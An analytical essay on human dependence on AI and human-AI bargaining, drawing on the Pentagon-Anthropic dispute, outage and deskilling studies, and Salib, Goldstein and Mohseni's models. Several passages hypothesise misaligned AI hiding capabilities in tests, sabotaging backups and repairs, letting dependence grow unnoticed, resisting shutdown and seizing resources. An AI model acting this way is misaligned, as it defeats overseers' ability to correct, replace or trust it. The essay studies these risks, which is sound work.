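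Anthropic's place inside military systems did not win it the terms it wanted. The Pentagon chose to bear the cost of switching rather than accept those terms, and a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The leverage belonged to Anthropic, since Claude itself withheld nothing. An AI bargaining from the same position would probably have done no better, because OpenAI signed a deal for classified work within hours of the blacklisting.

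The military seems to have become more dependent on AI in general. One official told Vincent that staff who hadn't run their work through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office." Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If he is right, replacing Claude with ChatGPT would change that figure very little. If the military lost all such models, it would need the 50 planners again, and after a few years many of them would have other jobs.

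Michael said relying on one model would have been a mistake for the Pentagon even without the dispute. Users can now choose among models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight ones. Finding alternatives is the usual response to leverage. The Strategist's *Power and interdependence in the Trump era* argues that US economic pressure gives other countries a stronger incentive to escape American networks in the long run. An AI system that exploited people's reliance on it could probably do so only once before they built substitutes. A system that understood this would have reason to stay cooperative and let the reliance grow, so a long record of good service is weak evidence that dependence on a system is safe.

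### When the substitute fails as well

A backup AI model doesn't help if the same failure stops both it and the main model. On November 18, 2025, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, along with the social network X and many other sites. A business that paid for both chatbots in case one failed could have lost access to both. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours.

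The month before, a fault in Amazon's cloud service disrupted Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, payment apps, some British banks and Amazon's own Ring doorbells over about 15 hours. Two automated processes had interfered with each other and deleted the address record for a database in Northern Virginia. Few users would have known that these services depended on that database. An organization that wants to estimate D for an AI system has to look for similar dependencies, such as a backup model that runs in the same data center or behind the same login service as the main one.

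AI companies also have outages. In June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT worked poorly for much of a day. Most people seem to have waited or used something else. These outages were inconvenient mostly because so many people noticed them at once, and we can infer little from them about a stoppage that lasted weeks.

Accidental outages are also a poor guide to how long service would be down in a dispute with an AI. Engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon were trying to restore service, and nothing was working against them. In a dispute, a misaligned AI might corrupt backups or interfere with the repair, and its developer might not want to restore it at all.

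A customer who changes suppliers to avoid a restriction may soon face it again. Vaid's experiments suggested that models from different companies may share dispositions, so a working substitute may still refuse the same work. Public pressure can also bring a restriction back. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added guardrails on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. According to Scientific American, these were much like the ones Anthropic had asked for.

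*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. Each institution may have a sensible plan to switch to the same rival, but if they all switch in the same week, the rival runs short of chips and their losses rise toward those in the last column of the table. A thousand companies like the software company above would each expect to lose $1.5 million, or $1.5 billion in total, but they could lose up to $35 billion if the rival can take none of them.

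### Where people are the fallback

If AI became unavailable in power, water or transport, the last fallback would usually be a person who can run the equipment without it. Much of the AI in power grids today forecasts demand, wind and sunshine or detects equipment that is about to fail, while older control software still operates the grid. If a forecasting model stopped, operators could maintain the power supply by using cruder forecasts and keeping more power plants in reserve, though this would be expensive.

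Official guidance aims to keep infrastructure operators from becoming dependent on AI. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to ask whether they need AI for a task at all, to keep people responsible for decisions, and to build in ways for a system to fail safely or for staff to bypass it. They consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions in these settings. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

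Such guidance is advisory, so a utility under pressure to cut costs can ignore it for years without visible consequences. The manual procedure may still exist on paper after the last person who has used it leaves. D then rises from hours to weeks, and nobody finds out until the system stops.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also lists human dependence as one reason an off switch may not be enough to stop an AI. Even if the switch works, the people in charge may be unwilling to use it. But the paper does not treat handing work to AI as a permanent loss of control. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The measure above gives the cost of replacing the system.

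### Lost skill, attachment and political support

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "enfeeblement" to mean growing dependence on AI for mental work that people used to do themselves. They class it as a systemic risk, which can develop without any AI system behaving badly. But loss of skill is only one reason people cannot easily stop using a system, and the other reasons call for different remedies.

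| Kind of dependence | How it raises the cost of stopping an AI | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost skill | People take longer to resume the work, or do it worse | Practice, and keeping staff who know the work |
| Emotional attachment | Some users will not accept an equally capable substitute | Notice, gradual change and other sources of support |
| Political support | Whoever orders a shutdown faces anger, lost votes or lost customers | Rules about shutdown that people agree on before a dispute |

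Doctors provide some of the most direct evidence of lost skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. In the three months before the clinics adopted AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. All 19 doctors were very experienced and had learned the skill before their clinics adopted AI.

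The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it directly affects L, because a clinic that loses its AI would perform worse than it did before it bought the system.

Randomized trials have also tested whether working with AI keeps people from learning a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with math practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one. On a later exam with no AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version of the chatbot that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

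Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. People who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code.

These studies cover weeks or months, and none of them measured how fast people recover a skill after they go back to working without AI. That speed largely determines D. A doctor who has become a little careless may need only a few weeks to recover, while a profession that has stopped training new members could need a decade.

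Losing a skill can weaken people's bargaining position even when it doesn't otherwise harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper doesn't count this as disempowering, because the person can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. But a ship's crew that can't navigate without GPS has more to lose if whoever controls it turns it off, even if the crew is happy to rely on it.

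Emotional attachment can also make an AI system hard to withdraw, even when a better replacement is available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. GPT-5 did better on most tests, so people using ChatGPT for work lost little or nothing by switching and may even have gained. Many users were distraught anyway. They missed GPT-4o's warm manner, and some said it was like losing a friend or partner. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

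OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. In January 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice, and on February 13 it removed the model from ChatGPT despite petitions and a campaign to save it. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Most had evidently moved on because they had had time and a familiar alternative. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people, but they could no longer change the decision.

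Users who wanted GPT-4o back argued for it and won a reprieve of about six months, without the model needing to bargain. A misaligned model that many people loved could get the same protection, whether or not it had tried to be loved. Six months could matter a lot if its developer were trying to shut it down for safety reasons and could not yet prove that those reasons were sound.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of people handing over their judgment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude on its consumer website. An automated tool rated each conversation for whether it could distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed a user in a severely vulnerable state. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships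 and lifestyle than in technical ones.

Some of the individual patterns look much like dependence. Some users called the AI "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others had it write every message in a romance, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying, then came back at once for the next instruction. A few later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me."

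Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trains its models on users' immediate approval might therefore unintentionally encourage such conversations. They also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in which users send feedback could explain the increase.

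The study provides less evidence about whether these users could manage without Claude, because it examined single conversations and didn't track people over months or after they lost access. It also mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could rarely see what users did next. The GPT-4o episode is better evidence about bargaining power because OpenAI took the model away.

Political support can protect an AI system even if nobody is fond of it and people could replace it with some effort. Hirschman's exporters wanted good relations with Germany because they depended on it for income, even where their country as a whole might have done better to diversify. A widely used AI system has similar supporters, including investors in its developer, consultants who earn fees for installing it, and managers who have promised savings that depend on it. They would lose from a shutdown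 even if the public gained, and they are easier to organize than the public.

This support mostly protects AI in general or a particular developer's business. It helps a specific misaligned model only if the model's backers would also lose from replacing it with another one. If the developer could switch models quickly, it would keep its customers and its share price, and lobbyists would have little reason to oppose the switch.

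### Keeping a way to stop

People can lower w while the AI is still working by keeping a replacement ready. The simplest way is to have a second supplier, which is cheap for an office chatbot because it takes only another subscription. In a classified network or a hospital, the organization has to secure, test and maintain every extra model, including ones it hardly uses. Because two models may depend on the same suppliers, it should also check that the second has a separate cloud service and enough reserved computing power to take over the full load.

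Older software can serve as a fallback where work has to continue at some basic level. A grid operator might keep a conventional control program running alongside the AI and compare their decisions every day. The program would be less efficient, but people would understand it, and it would share none of the AI's dispositions. However, the operator would have to keep updating it, because the grid changes every year and an old program would eventually stop matching it.

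Retained staff are more flexible and more expensive. They lose their skills unless they use them, so an organization has to give them real work that AI could do more cheaply. In 2013, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, out of concern that autopilots were eroding their skills. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

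Drills show whether any of these arrangements work. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to build systems that survive the shutdowns. In an AI drill, an organization would switch off a model for a day and record what stopped, who could do the work instead and how long they took. The organization would then have a measured value of D instead of a guess.

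The invented numbers from before give a rough idea of who would willingly pay for this. Say the grid operator spends $10 million a year on staff and drills that would let people take over in half a day. If all AI stopped, this preparation would cut the loss from $2.5 billion to $120 million, so it pays for itself if the chance of such a stoppage is above about 0.4% a year. The software company might practice by going without AI for one day a month, which costs it $3 million a year. If this halved its recovery time to 60 days, it would save $15 million per stoppage. The drills would therefore make financial sense only if the company expected a stoppage at least every five years, and most companies would probably skip them.

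Neither calculation includes the effect on bargaining. Preparing for a stoppage also makes it easier to refuse an AI's demands or to shut it down on suspicion, and people get that benefit even if no stoppage ever happens. But most of the benefit goes to people outside the company that prepares. When the software company shortens its recovery, it makes it slightly easier for the developer or a government to switch off a model that thousands of companies use, and no one pays the software company for that. Regulators already require banks to hold capital for a similar reason, since one bank's failure hurts others. They could require shutdown drills at companies where losing AI would do the most harm, starting with power companies.

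## When mutual dependence supports peace and when it stops

An AI can also depend on people. It runs on chips that people make and maintain, and if it sells its work, it would lose its customers in a conflict. When both sides stand to lose a great deal, they have more reason to settle.

The trade disruption hypothesis in political science holds that trading partners are less likely to fight. Goldstein relies on it when he recommends more trade between humans and AI systems. In the bargaining model, lost trade adds to each side's losses from conflict. If a fight would do damage worth 0.1 of the prize to each side, the bargaining range is 0.2 wide. If it would also end trade worth 0.1 to each side, the range widens to 0.4. Goldstein adds that a rising power may have less reason to renegotiate with a partner it trades with profitably, which would ease the commitment problem.

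Evidence from human conflicts mostly suggests that trade supports peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is the best of this evidence on cause and effect, though it measured votes rather than violence. There are well-known exceptions, such as Britain and Germany, which traded heavily until they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, neither side was about to stop needing the other.

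### Trade backed by law

Salib and Goldstein start from a game in which humans and a misaligned AI can each attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

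Salib and Goldstein think current law makes this worse because AI systems are property. An owner can take whatever an AI earns, cancel any deal with it and delete it. They would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can.

A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. The argument relies instead on ordinary trades, such as computing power for a vaccine, which a court can enforce and the parties can keep making. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

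This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades are necessary, but this holds only for very patient parties. A party that values each trade 0.1% less than the one before would value an endless series at 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and would rather attack. Trading is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The numbers are illustrative, but trades have to be large or frequent relative to the gains from a takeover.

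Even when both sides are patient, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights early, while people could still take an AI's work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would make people's intention to cooperate more believable.

The proposal would withhold some rights from AI systems. A right to reproduce could let them outnumber people by orders of magnitude, a right to self-improvement could shift power suddenly, and a right to privacy could keep new capabilities hidden. The proposal would also impose duties on AI systems, such as keeping records of how they use their computing power and not investing in weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since many violations would do no immediate harm.

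Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could backfire, because an AI might trade peacefully until it was rich and powerful enough to do without people, then attack when people could not win. They still expect rights to reduce the risk overall, largely because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway. If developers could control such a system for several years without granting it rights, the case for letting it accumulate property would be much weaker.

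### Credible promises and monitoring

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) also proposes legal freedoms for AI systems. He expects some of the first capable AI agents to have goals of their own but to be too weak to take over by force. He argues that they would have less reason to deceive people if they could pursue those goals openly and legally. He contrasts this with AI control, the approach of preventing untrusted systems from gaining autonomy or getting around safety measures.

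Some legal and economic standing would also make human promises to AI systems more believable. An AI with a bank account can check whether it has been paid and, if it hasn't, sue or stop working for that customer. A model that keeps no records between conversations and has no access to the outside world can't do any of this.

In online discussions of ideas like Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), participants distinguish tight from loose deployment. In a tight deployment, the developer filters and edits the AI's inputs and outputs, and may alter its internal activity. The AI might see only heavily paraphrased text. In a loose deployment, the AI navigates the internet on its own, uses sound and video, and perhaps controls a robot.

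A developer that controls everything an AI sees can easily fake a promise, so the AI has little reason to believe a real one. The rich surroundings of a loose deployment are much harder to fake. One participant likened this to the difference between forging an email from a well-known person and faking a video call. But loose deployment also makes it harder, and perhaps impossible, for people to monitor the AI or check that it is keeping its side of a deal.

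The same participant thought tight deployment was probably safer but less useful, and did not recommend loosening it to get better deals. Companies may loosen it anyway because customers will pay for more useful agents, and that would make the companies' promises easier for an AI to believe. This argument rests on intuition, and it gets weaker as video becomes easier to fake. The access that lets an AI check a promise would often also help it in a dispute.

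### Mohseni's model

A peaceful agreement can still be a bad one for people. Mohseni therefore asks when bargaining leaves humans better off than they were before AI. In his model, humans and AI systems divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and the AI side gets the rest. The outcome depends on six other quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | What Mohseni assumes about the future |
| --- | --- | --- |
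| Capability (κ) | How much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources | Rises |
| Independence (θ) | The fraction of its productivity the AI would keep without human help | Rises with capability |
| Humans' cost of conflict | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails | Rises with capability |
| The AI's cost of conflict (γ) | What humans can make the AI lose, as a fraction of its full output | Falls as capability rises |
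| The AI's bargaining power | Advantages such as patience and speed that the costs of conflict leave out | Rises with capability |
| Alignment (α) | The weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 | Varies from case to case |

Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about people at all and that humans cannot impose any costs on it. With all the resources and no human help, it would produce κθ. If it gives humans a share x that is large enough to keep their labor, institutions and infrastructure going, it produces κ(1 − x). The agreement benefits the AI only if

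κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ

Humans benefit only if x is larger than x<sub>h</sub>, the share they need to be as well off as before AI. An agreement that benefits both is therefore possible only if

x<sub>h</sub> < 1 − θ

The minimum share that keeps human labor and institutions going must also be below 1 − θ, but in the examples here it is much smaller than x<sub>h</sub>.

The condition for peace does not depend on how capable the AI is. A more capable AI gets more from working with people, but it would also get more without them. Both amounts grow in the same proportion, so the fraction of resources it is willing to give up stays the same.

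If humans need a share of 0.3, for instance, the results are:

| Independence | Capability | AI's output without humans | AI's output if humans get 0.3 | Shares that benefit both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7 | Between 0.3 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 700 | Between 0.3 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 7 | None |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | None |

With an independence of 0.8, the AI would give humans at most a 0.2 share of resources. Under the welfare formula in Mohseni's examples, human welfare would then be about 77% of its level before AI. Humans could still be better off than before if AI made resources more than five times as productive in their hands, because they would then need a share smaller than 0.2. But if the AI is fully independent, giving humans any share leaves it worse off.

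People can also gain leverage by being able to hurt the AI. If they can destroy a share γ of its full output, the most it would concede rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. Suppose its independence, θ, is 0.8 and people could destroy 150 of its full output of 1,000. Then γ is 0.15 and the AI would concede up to 0.35, which is enough. If its full output rises to 10,000 and people can still destroy only 150, γ falls to 0.015 and the AI would concede at most 0.215. So capability does matter when human leverage comes from threats. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests on threats alone as mutual benefit, since the AI would do better without humans.

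The basic version of the model describes a much stronger AI than any in use today. It assumes that if bargaining fails, the AI keeps all the resources and only becomes less productive. An AI that its developer can switch off would lose nearly everything, so γ would be close to θ and the AI might accept almost any terms. People have a strong bargaining position over such a system, but it comes more from their ability to switch the system off than from trade.

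### How the gains from trade are divided

Bargaining may not produce an agreement that benefits both sides, even when one is possible. Mohseni uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. He gives more weight in this product to the gain of the side with more bargaining power.

The next table shows the results of his formulas for an AI with an independence of 0.5. Humans again need a share of 0.3, and in a breakdown they would lose half of what they had before AI.

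| AI's bargaining power (0 to 1) | Human share | Human welfare compared with before AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 115% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 96% |
| Close to 1 | 0.11 | 50% |

In the last row, the AI could give humans up to 0.5 and still gain, but it gives them 0.11 because they would accept that rather than let bargaining fail. If humans would do very badly without an agreement, the AI gives them only enough to keep their labor and institutions going, which can happen even when it depends on them completely.

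Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. An agreement good for both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but an AI with no care for people agreed to one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show that an AI's need for people is a poor guide to how well people will do. In another example, the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise together with humans' losses from conflict. Humans end up worse off than they started when independence is about 0.34, although an agreement that benefits both sides remains possible until it reaches 0.67.

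### Halting an AI that cannot commit

The commitment problem appears in a two-period version of the model, where humans can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep their current terms. They halt it if they expect worse terms later. Both sides may lose as a result, because the later AI could produce enough to make both better off but cannot commit in advance to giving humans a larger share. If the AI can make a binding promise in the first period, humans halt the transition only when continuing could not benefit both sides.

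This problem can get worse when an AI cares somewhat about people. In Mohseni's example, capability rises from 2 to 100, and he varies the later AI's independence and bargaining power. With an alignment of 0, humans halt wastefully in 65% of cases. At 0.8, they do so in 86%, because the first AI already lets them have all the resources, so they have more to protect by stopping. The share falls to 43% at 0.99 and reaches zero by 0.998.

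Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AI systems to future terms while people can still halt. Later, the systems might outthink whoever enforces the terms, and people would have to negotiate any new arrangement from a weaker position.

People also need to know when to stop an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has reason to hide its abilities in tests. In Mohseni's model, this holds for both aligned and misaligned systems, as long as hiding takes little effort, detection is unlikely and highly capable systems are not too common. People then cannot learn from tests how capable an AI is, and an AI caught hiding its capability is no more likely to be misaligned than one that wasn't caught.

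### Will AI systems stop needing people?

Mohseni assumes that an AI's independence from people rises with its capability, and doesn't derive this from the model. He names two developments that would end the dependence: systems that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. The two could arrive at very different times. An AI can be an excellent programmer and still need people to build chip factories, connect power lines and repair cooling systems. Economists also point out that new tasks for people may keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end.

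The most optimistic version of this argument relies on comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She hires an accountant who takes a full hour, because paying $300 is cheaper than giving up $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might hire them to maintain its servers so that it could use its scarce computing power for something it valued more.

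Whether mutual dependence supports peace depends on what is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips has reason to employ people. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might prefer to take the world's power supply and let people starve. An AI could also trade with people for land or other resources, but only until people had sold all they owned.

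Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, so independence is below 1. If human help accounted for 5% of the AI's productivity, the AI would give up at most 5% of the resources, and people who needed 30% would still be worse off than before. Competition between AI systems for human workers could raise the human share to that 5%, but no further. He mentions that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

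### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once an AI needs nobody and people can do it little harm, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. For a fully independent AI, Mohseni derives a minimum degree of alignment that holds however the two sides bargain:

α ≥ κx<sub>h</sub> / (κx<sub>h</sub> + b<sub>H</sub>)

Here b<sub>H</sub> is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in his units. If humans need a share of 0.3, the AI must give their welfare a weight of at least 0.32 at a capability of 1, 0.83 at 10 and 0.98 at 100. The exact values depend on how one measures each side's welfare, so only the trend means much. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal when it leaves resources to people, so it must give their welfare more weight.

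The trend depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that as its capability grows, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. This assumption may be false, since some misaligned systems may want only modest resources. Mohseni therefore solved the model again without this growth in value. Among cases with high independence, high bargaining power and heavy human losses from conflict, the typical alignment required fell from 0.98 to 0.51. So an AI with modest goals could leave people well off without being almost perfectly aligned, but it would still have to care about them somewhat.

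Economic growth could help too, by making it easier to support people. If the resources people hold became more productive as fast as the AI became more capable, the required alignment would stay below some level short of 1. Mohseni doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy. He also notes that an AI that gets nothing in return would still lose something by supporting people, even if it took little to do so.

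According to Mohseni, Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people keep what they had before AI if such an AI can get what it wants without taking anything from them. But the AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

He also agrees that an AI with a bounded goal has little reason to harm people who want only to consume, because satisfying them takes few resources. But he argues that people who also want to be able to correct the AI are harder to satisfy, whether or not its goals are bounded. The AI has to care about them enough to accept correction, and the more reliably correction works, the more it has to care.

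### Many people and many AI systems

Most of the model treats humanity as one party, although AI systems may need some people much more than others. Workers who offer the same thing undercut one another's prices, so the AI's need for human work in general doesn't protect them individually. For protection, they need either to control something the AI cannot get elsewhere or to form a coalition that sells their work jointly.

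In one example, a small elite controls the computing supply chain. Even if the AI has no alignment, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 even when its independence is only 0.5. Mohseni reports that this gap comes from his assumptions that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If he gives everyone the elite's figures for both, the rest need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The example shows how average welfare could hide large losses, but not how likely such a split is.

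Having several AI systems instead of one does not necessarily help people. Mohseni supposes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant gives some of its resources to humans, so a misaligned one that gives nothing grows faster unless people or other systems punish it. If aligned variants give humans 30% of their resources, punishment has to take at least 30% of a misaligned variant's resources on average. Monitors that catch half of the misaligned variants and take 80% of what they have would be enough, since they would take 40% on average.

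But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. With these numbers, aligned variants recover if misaligned ones make up less than a quarter of the population, but above that share the misaligned ones take over. Developers can also choose which models to copy and which to retire, and Mohseni counts this as a sanction. Under his result, people therefore have a lot of influence while they still make those choices.

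### Institutions that needed people

Salib and Goldstein would address many of these problems through law, but Mohseni argues that rights to trade keep the peace only while the AI gains more from trade than from taking what it wants. As the AI becomes independent, its gains from trading with people shrink to nothing. Courts protect retired people who live on savings, but they could protect people in this position only if someone enforced the law against the AI. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much it cares about them, while a limit built into the first AI is a form of alignment.

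This reply is strong but leaves one possibility open. AI systems might uphold property law because they need it to deal with one another, and people could benefit from that even if they had nothing to sell. People's safety would then depend on how hard it was for AI systems to agree on an exception for human property, which might be easy for copies with the same weights.

According to Mohseni, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors argue in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment" that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labor and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and a company that needs workers both lose something when people are unhappy enough to leave or refuse. If AI takes over the work, governments and companies lose this reason to keep people satisfied, even if no AI system ever attacks anyone or breaks a law.

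Mohseni points to a related pattern among today's governments, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on tax revenue. The evidence comes mainly from states with oil revenue, whose rulers still need some people, such as soldiers and officials. Norway is an exception, since it is rich in oil and democratic. But its democracy was well established before it found oil, which fits Mohseni's advice to settle the terms while people still have leverage.

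### Whose dependence keeps the peace

The two-period example of preventive action shows why it matters who depends on whom. When humans made the final offer and the AI's later chance of winning was 0.4, peace and acting at once were both worth 1.7 to humans. If the AI came to rely on people, so that a later conflict would reduce its payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would settle for 0.2 instead of 0.3. Humans could then keep 0.8 in the second period, and peace would be worth 1.8 to them.

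If humans become more dependent instead, the effect is the opposite. In the version where the AI makes the final offer, the tipping point was a later chance of 0.2 for the AI. If humans would lose 0.2 in a later conflict instead of 0.1, and the AI's chance stays at 0.1, they can expect 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in the second period, and peace is worth 1.7 to them. Any rise in the AI's chance then makes it better for humans to act at once.

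Integrating an AI into the economy therefore restrains it only while it needs people. Wide deployment quickly makes people more dependent on AI, but it gives the AI a lasting reason to cooperate only if people supply something it cannot make, take or buy elsewhere. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems need still requires people, which counts of users or contracts do not measure. The share that requires people could fall sharply in a year when robots learned to run data centers and chip factories, even if office workers' use of AI did not grow.

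## Does pacing deployment help more than pacing training?

Goldstein would respond to a coming shift in power by slowing the growth of AI capabilities. But the number of copies, their access and people's dependence on them can keep growing after a model is trained, so slowing that growth might help as much or more. A developer paces training when it deliberately limits how fast its models become more capable. It paces deployment when it limits how fast it puts them to use, for instance by capping the number of copies, withholding permissions or admitting customers in stages.

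No published work seems to argue in full that pacing deployment does more to prevent commitment problems. The version here is a reconstruction from bargaining theory and from what AI companies and their critics have written:

1. Commitment problems arise when one side expects the other to become stronger.
2. Deployment can make AI systems stronger in a dispute while their capability stays the same.
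3. Developers can control, observe and reverse deployment more easily than training.
4. Therefore, pacing deployment does more than pacing training to prevent commitment problems.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Even if deployment shifts power and is easy to slow, training could shift power far more. Slowing deployment might also only postpone the shift and make it larger.

The claim about expected shifts comes from Fearon and Powell and is the least disputed of the four. It also limits what any kind of pacing can achieve. A developer that slows down without announcing it gains little, because people who still expect a surge have as much reason to act as before. A preventive shutdown is also not always a mistake, because sometimes no later deal could have left both sides better off, as in Mohseni's model.

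### How dependence alone can break a deal

In the two-period example, humans acted at once because the AI's chance of prevailing was about to rise from 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose instead that its chance stays at 0.1, but people come to rely on the AI, which raises their cost of conflict from 0.1 to 0.4. In the second period, humans could get only 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 by fighting, and the AI would concede no more than that. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to humans and acting now is worth 1.7, so they act now, as they did when the AI's chance of prevailing rose.

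The result reverses if people already depend heavily on the AI. If humans would lose 0.4 in a conflict today, acting now is worth only 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 to them, so they keep the peace. But they get poor terms, because they would accept any deal worth at least 1.4 in total. They could hold out for 1.7 when they would have lost only 0.1 in a conflict.

| Human cost of conflict now | Human cost later | Value of acting now | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
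| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | The deal holds |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Humans act now |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Humans are indifferent |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | The deal holds, on poor terms |

Once people depend on an AI system, that dependence deters them from acting against it, so they have a reason to act while it is still growing. The system is most exposed when people can see their dependence coming but could still manage without it. A misaligned system that understood this would want the dependence to grow before anyone noticed the trend.

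A short formula covers both versions of the example. Let p be the AI's chance of prevailing now, Δp the rise in that chance, and Δc the rise in what a conflict would cost humans. Humans do better by acting now when

Δp + Δc > p

If humans wait, they get the first prize for certain instead of risking it in a fight, and that certainty is worth p to them. But they face worse odds or heavier losses later. If p is 0.1, waiting is no longer worthwhile once either their chance of losing or their losses rise by more than 0.1.

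Slower deployment can prevent a conflict without preserving humans' bargaining position. Suppose there are five periods, each with a prize of 1, and whoever wins a conflict takes all the prizes that remain. As humans become more dependent on AI, the amount they would lose from a conflict rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in four steps of 0.075. Each step is smaller than 0.1, so humans never gain by starting a conflict early. But by the last period they can get only 0.5, compared with 0.8 if their dependence had not grown.

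A longer future also exposes a weakness in the case for pacing deployment. People bear the cost of a conflict once, but the winner keeps every later prize. If R prizes remain after the current one, humans act now when

R × Δp + Δc > p

With ten later prizes, a rise of 0.01 in the AI's chance of prevailing matters as much as a rise of 0.1 in the human cost. So when the stakes are long-lasting, slowing customers' adoption addresses the less important quantity, the human cost. Copies, network access and credentials also raise the AI's chance of prevailing, so limiting them looks better by this measure.

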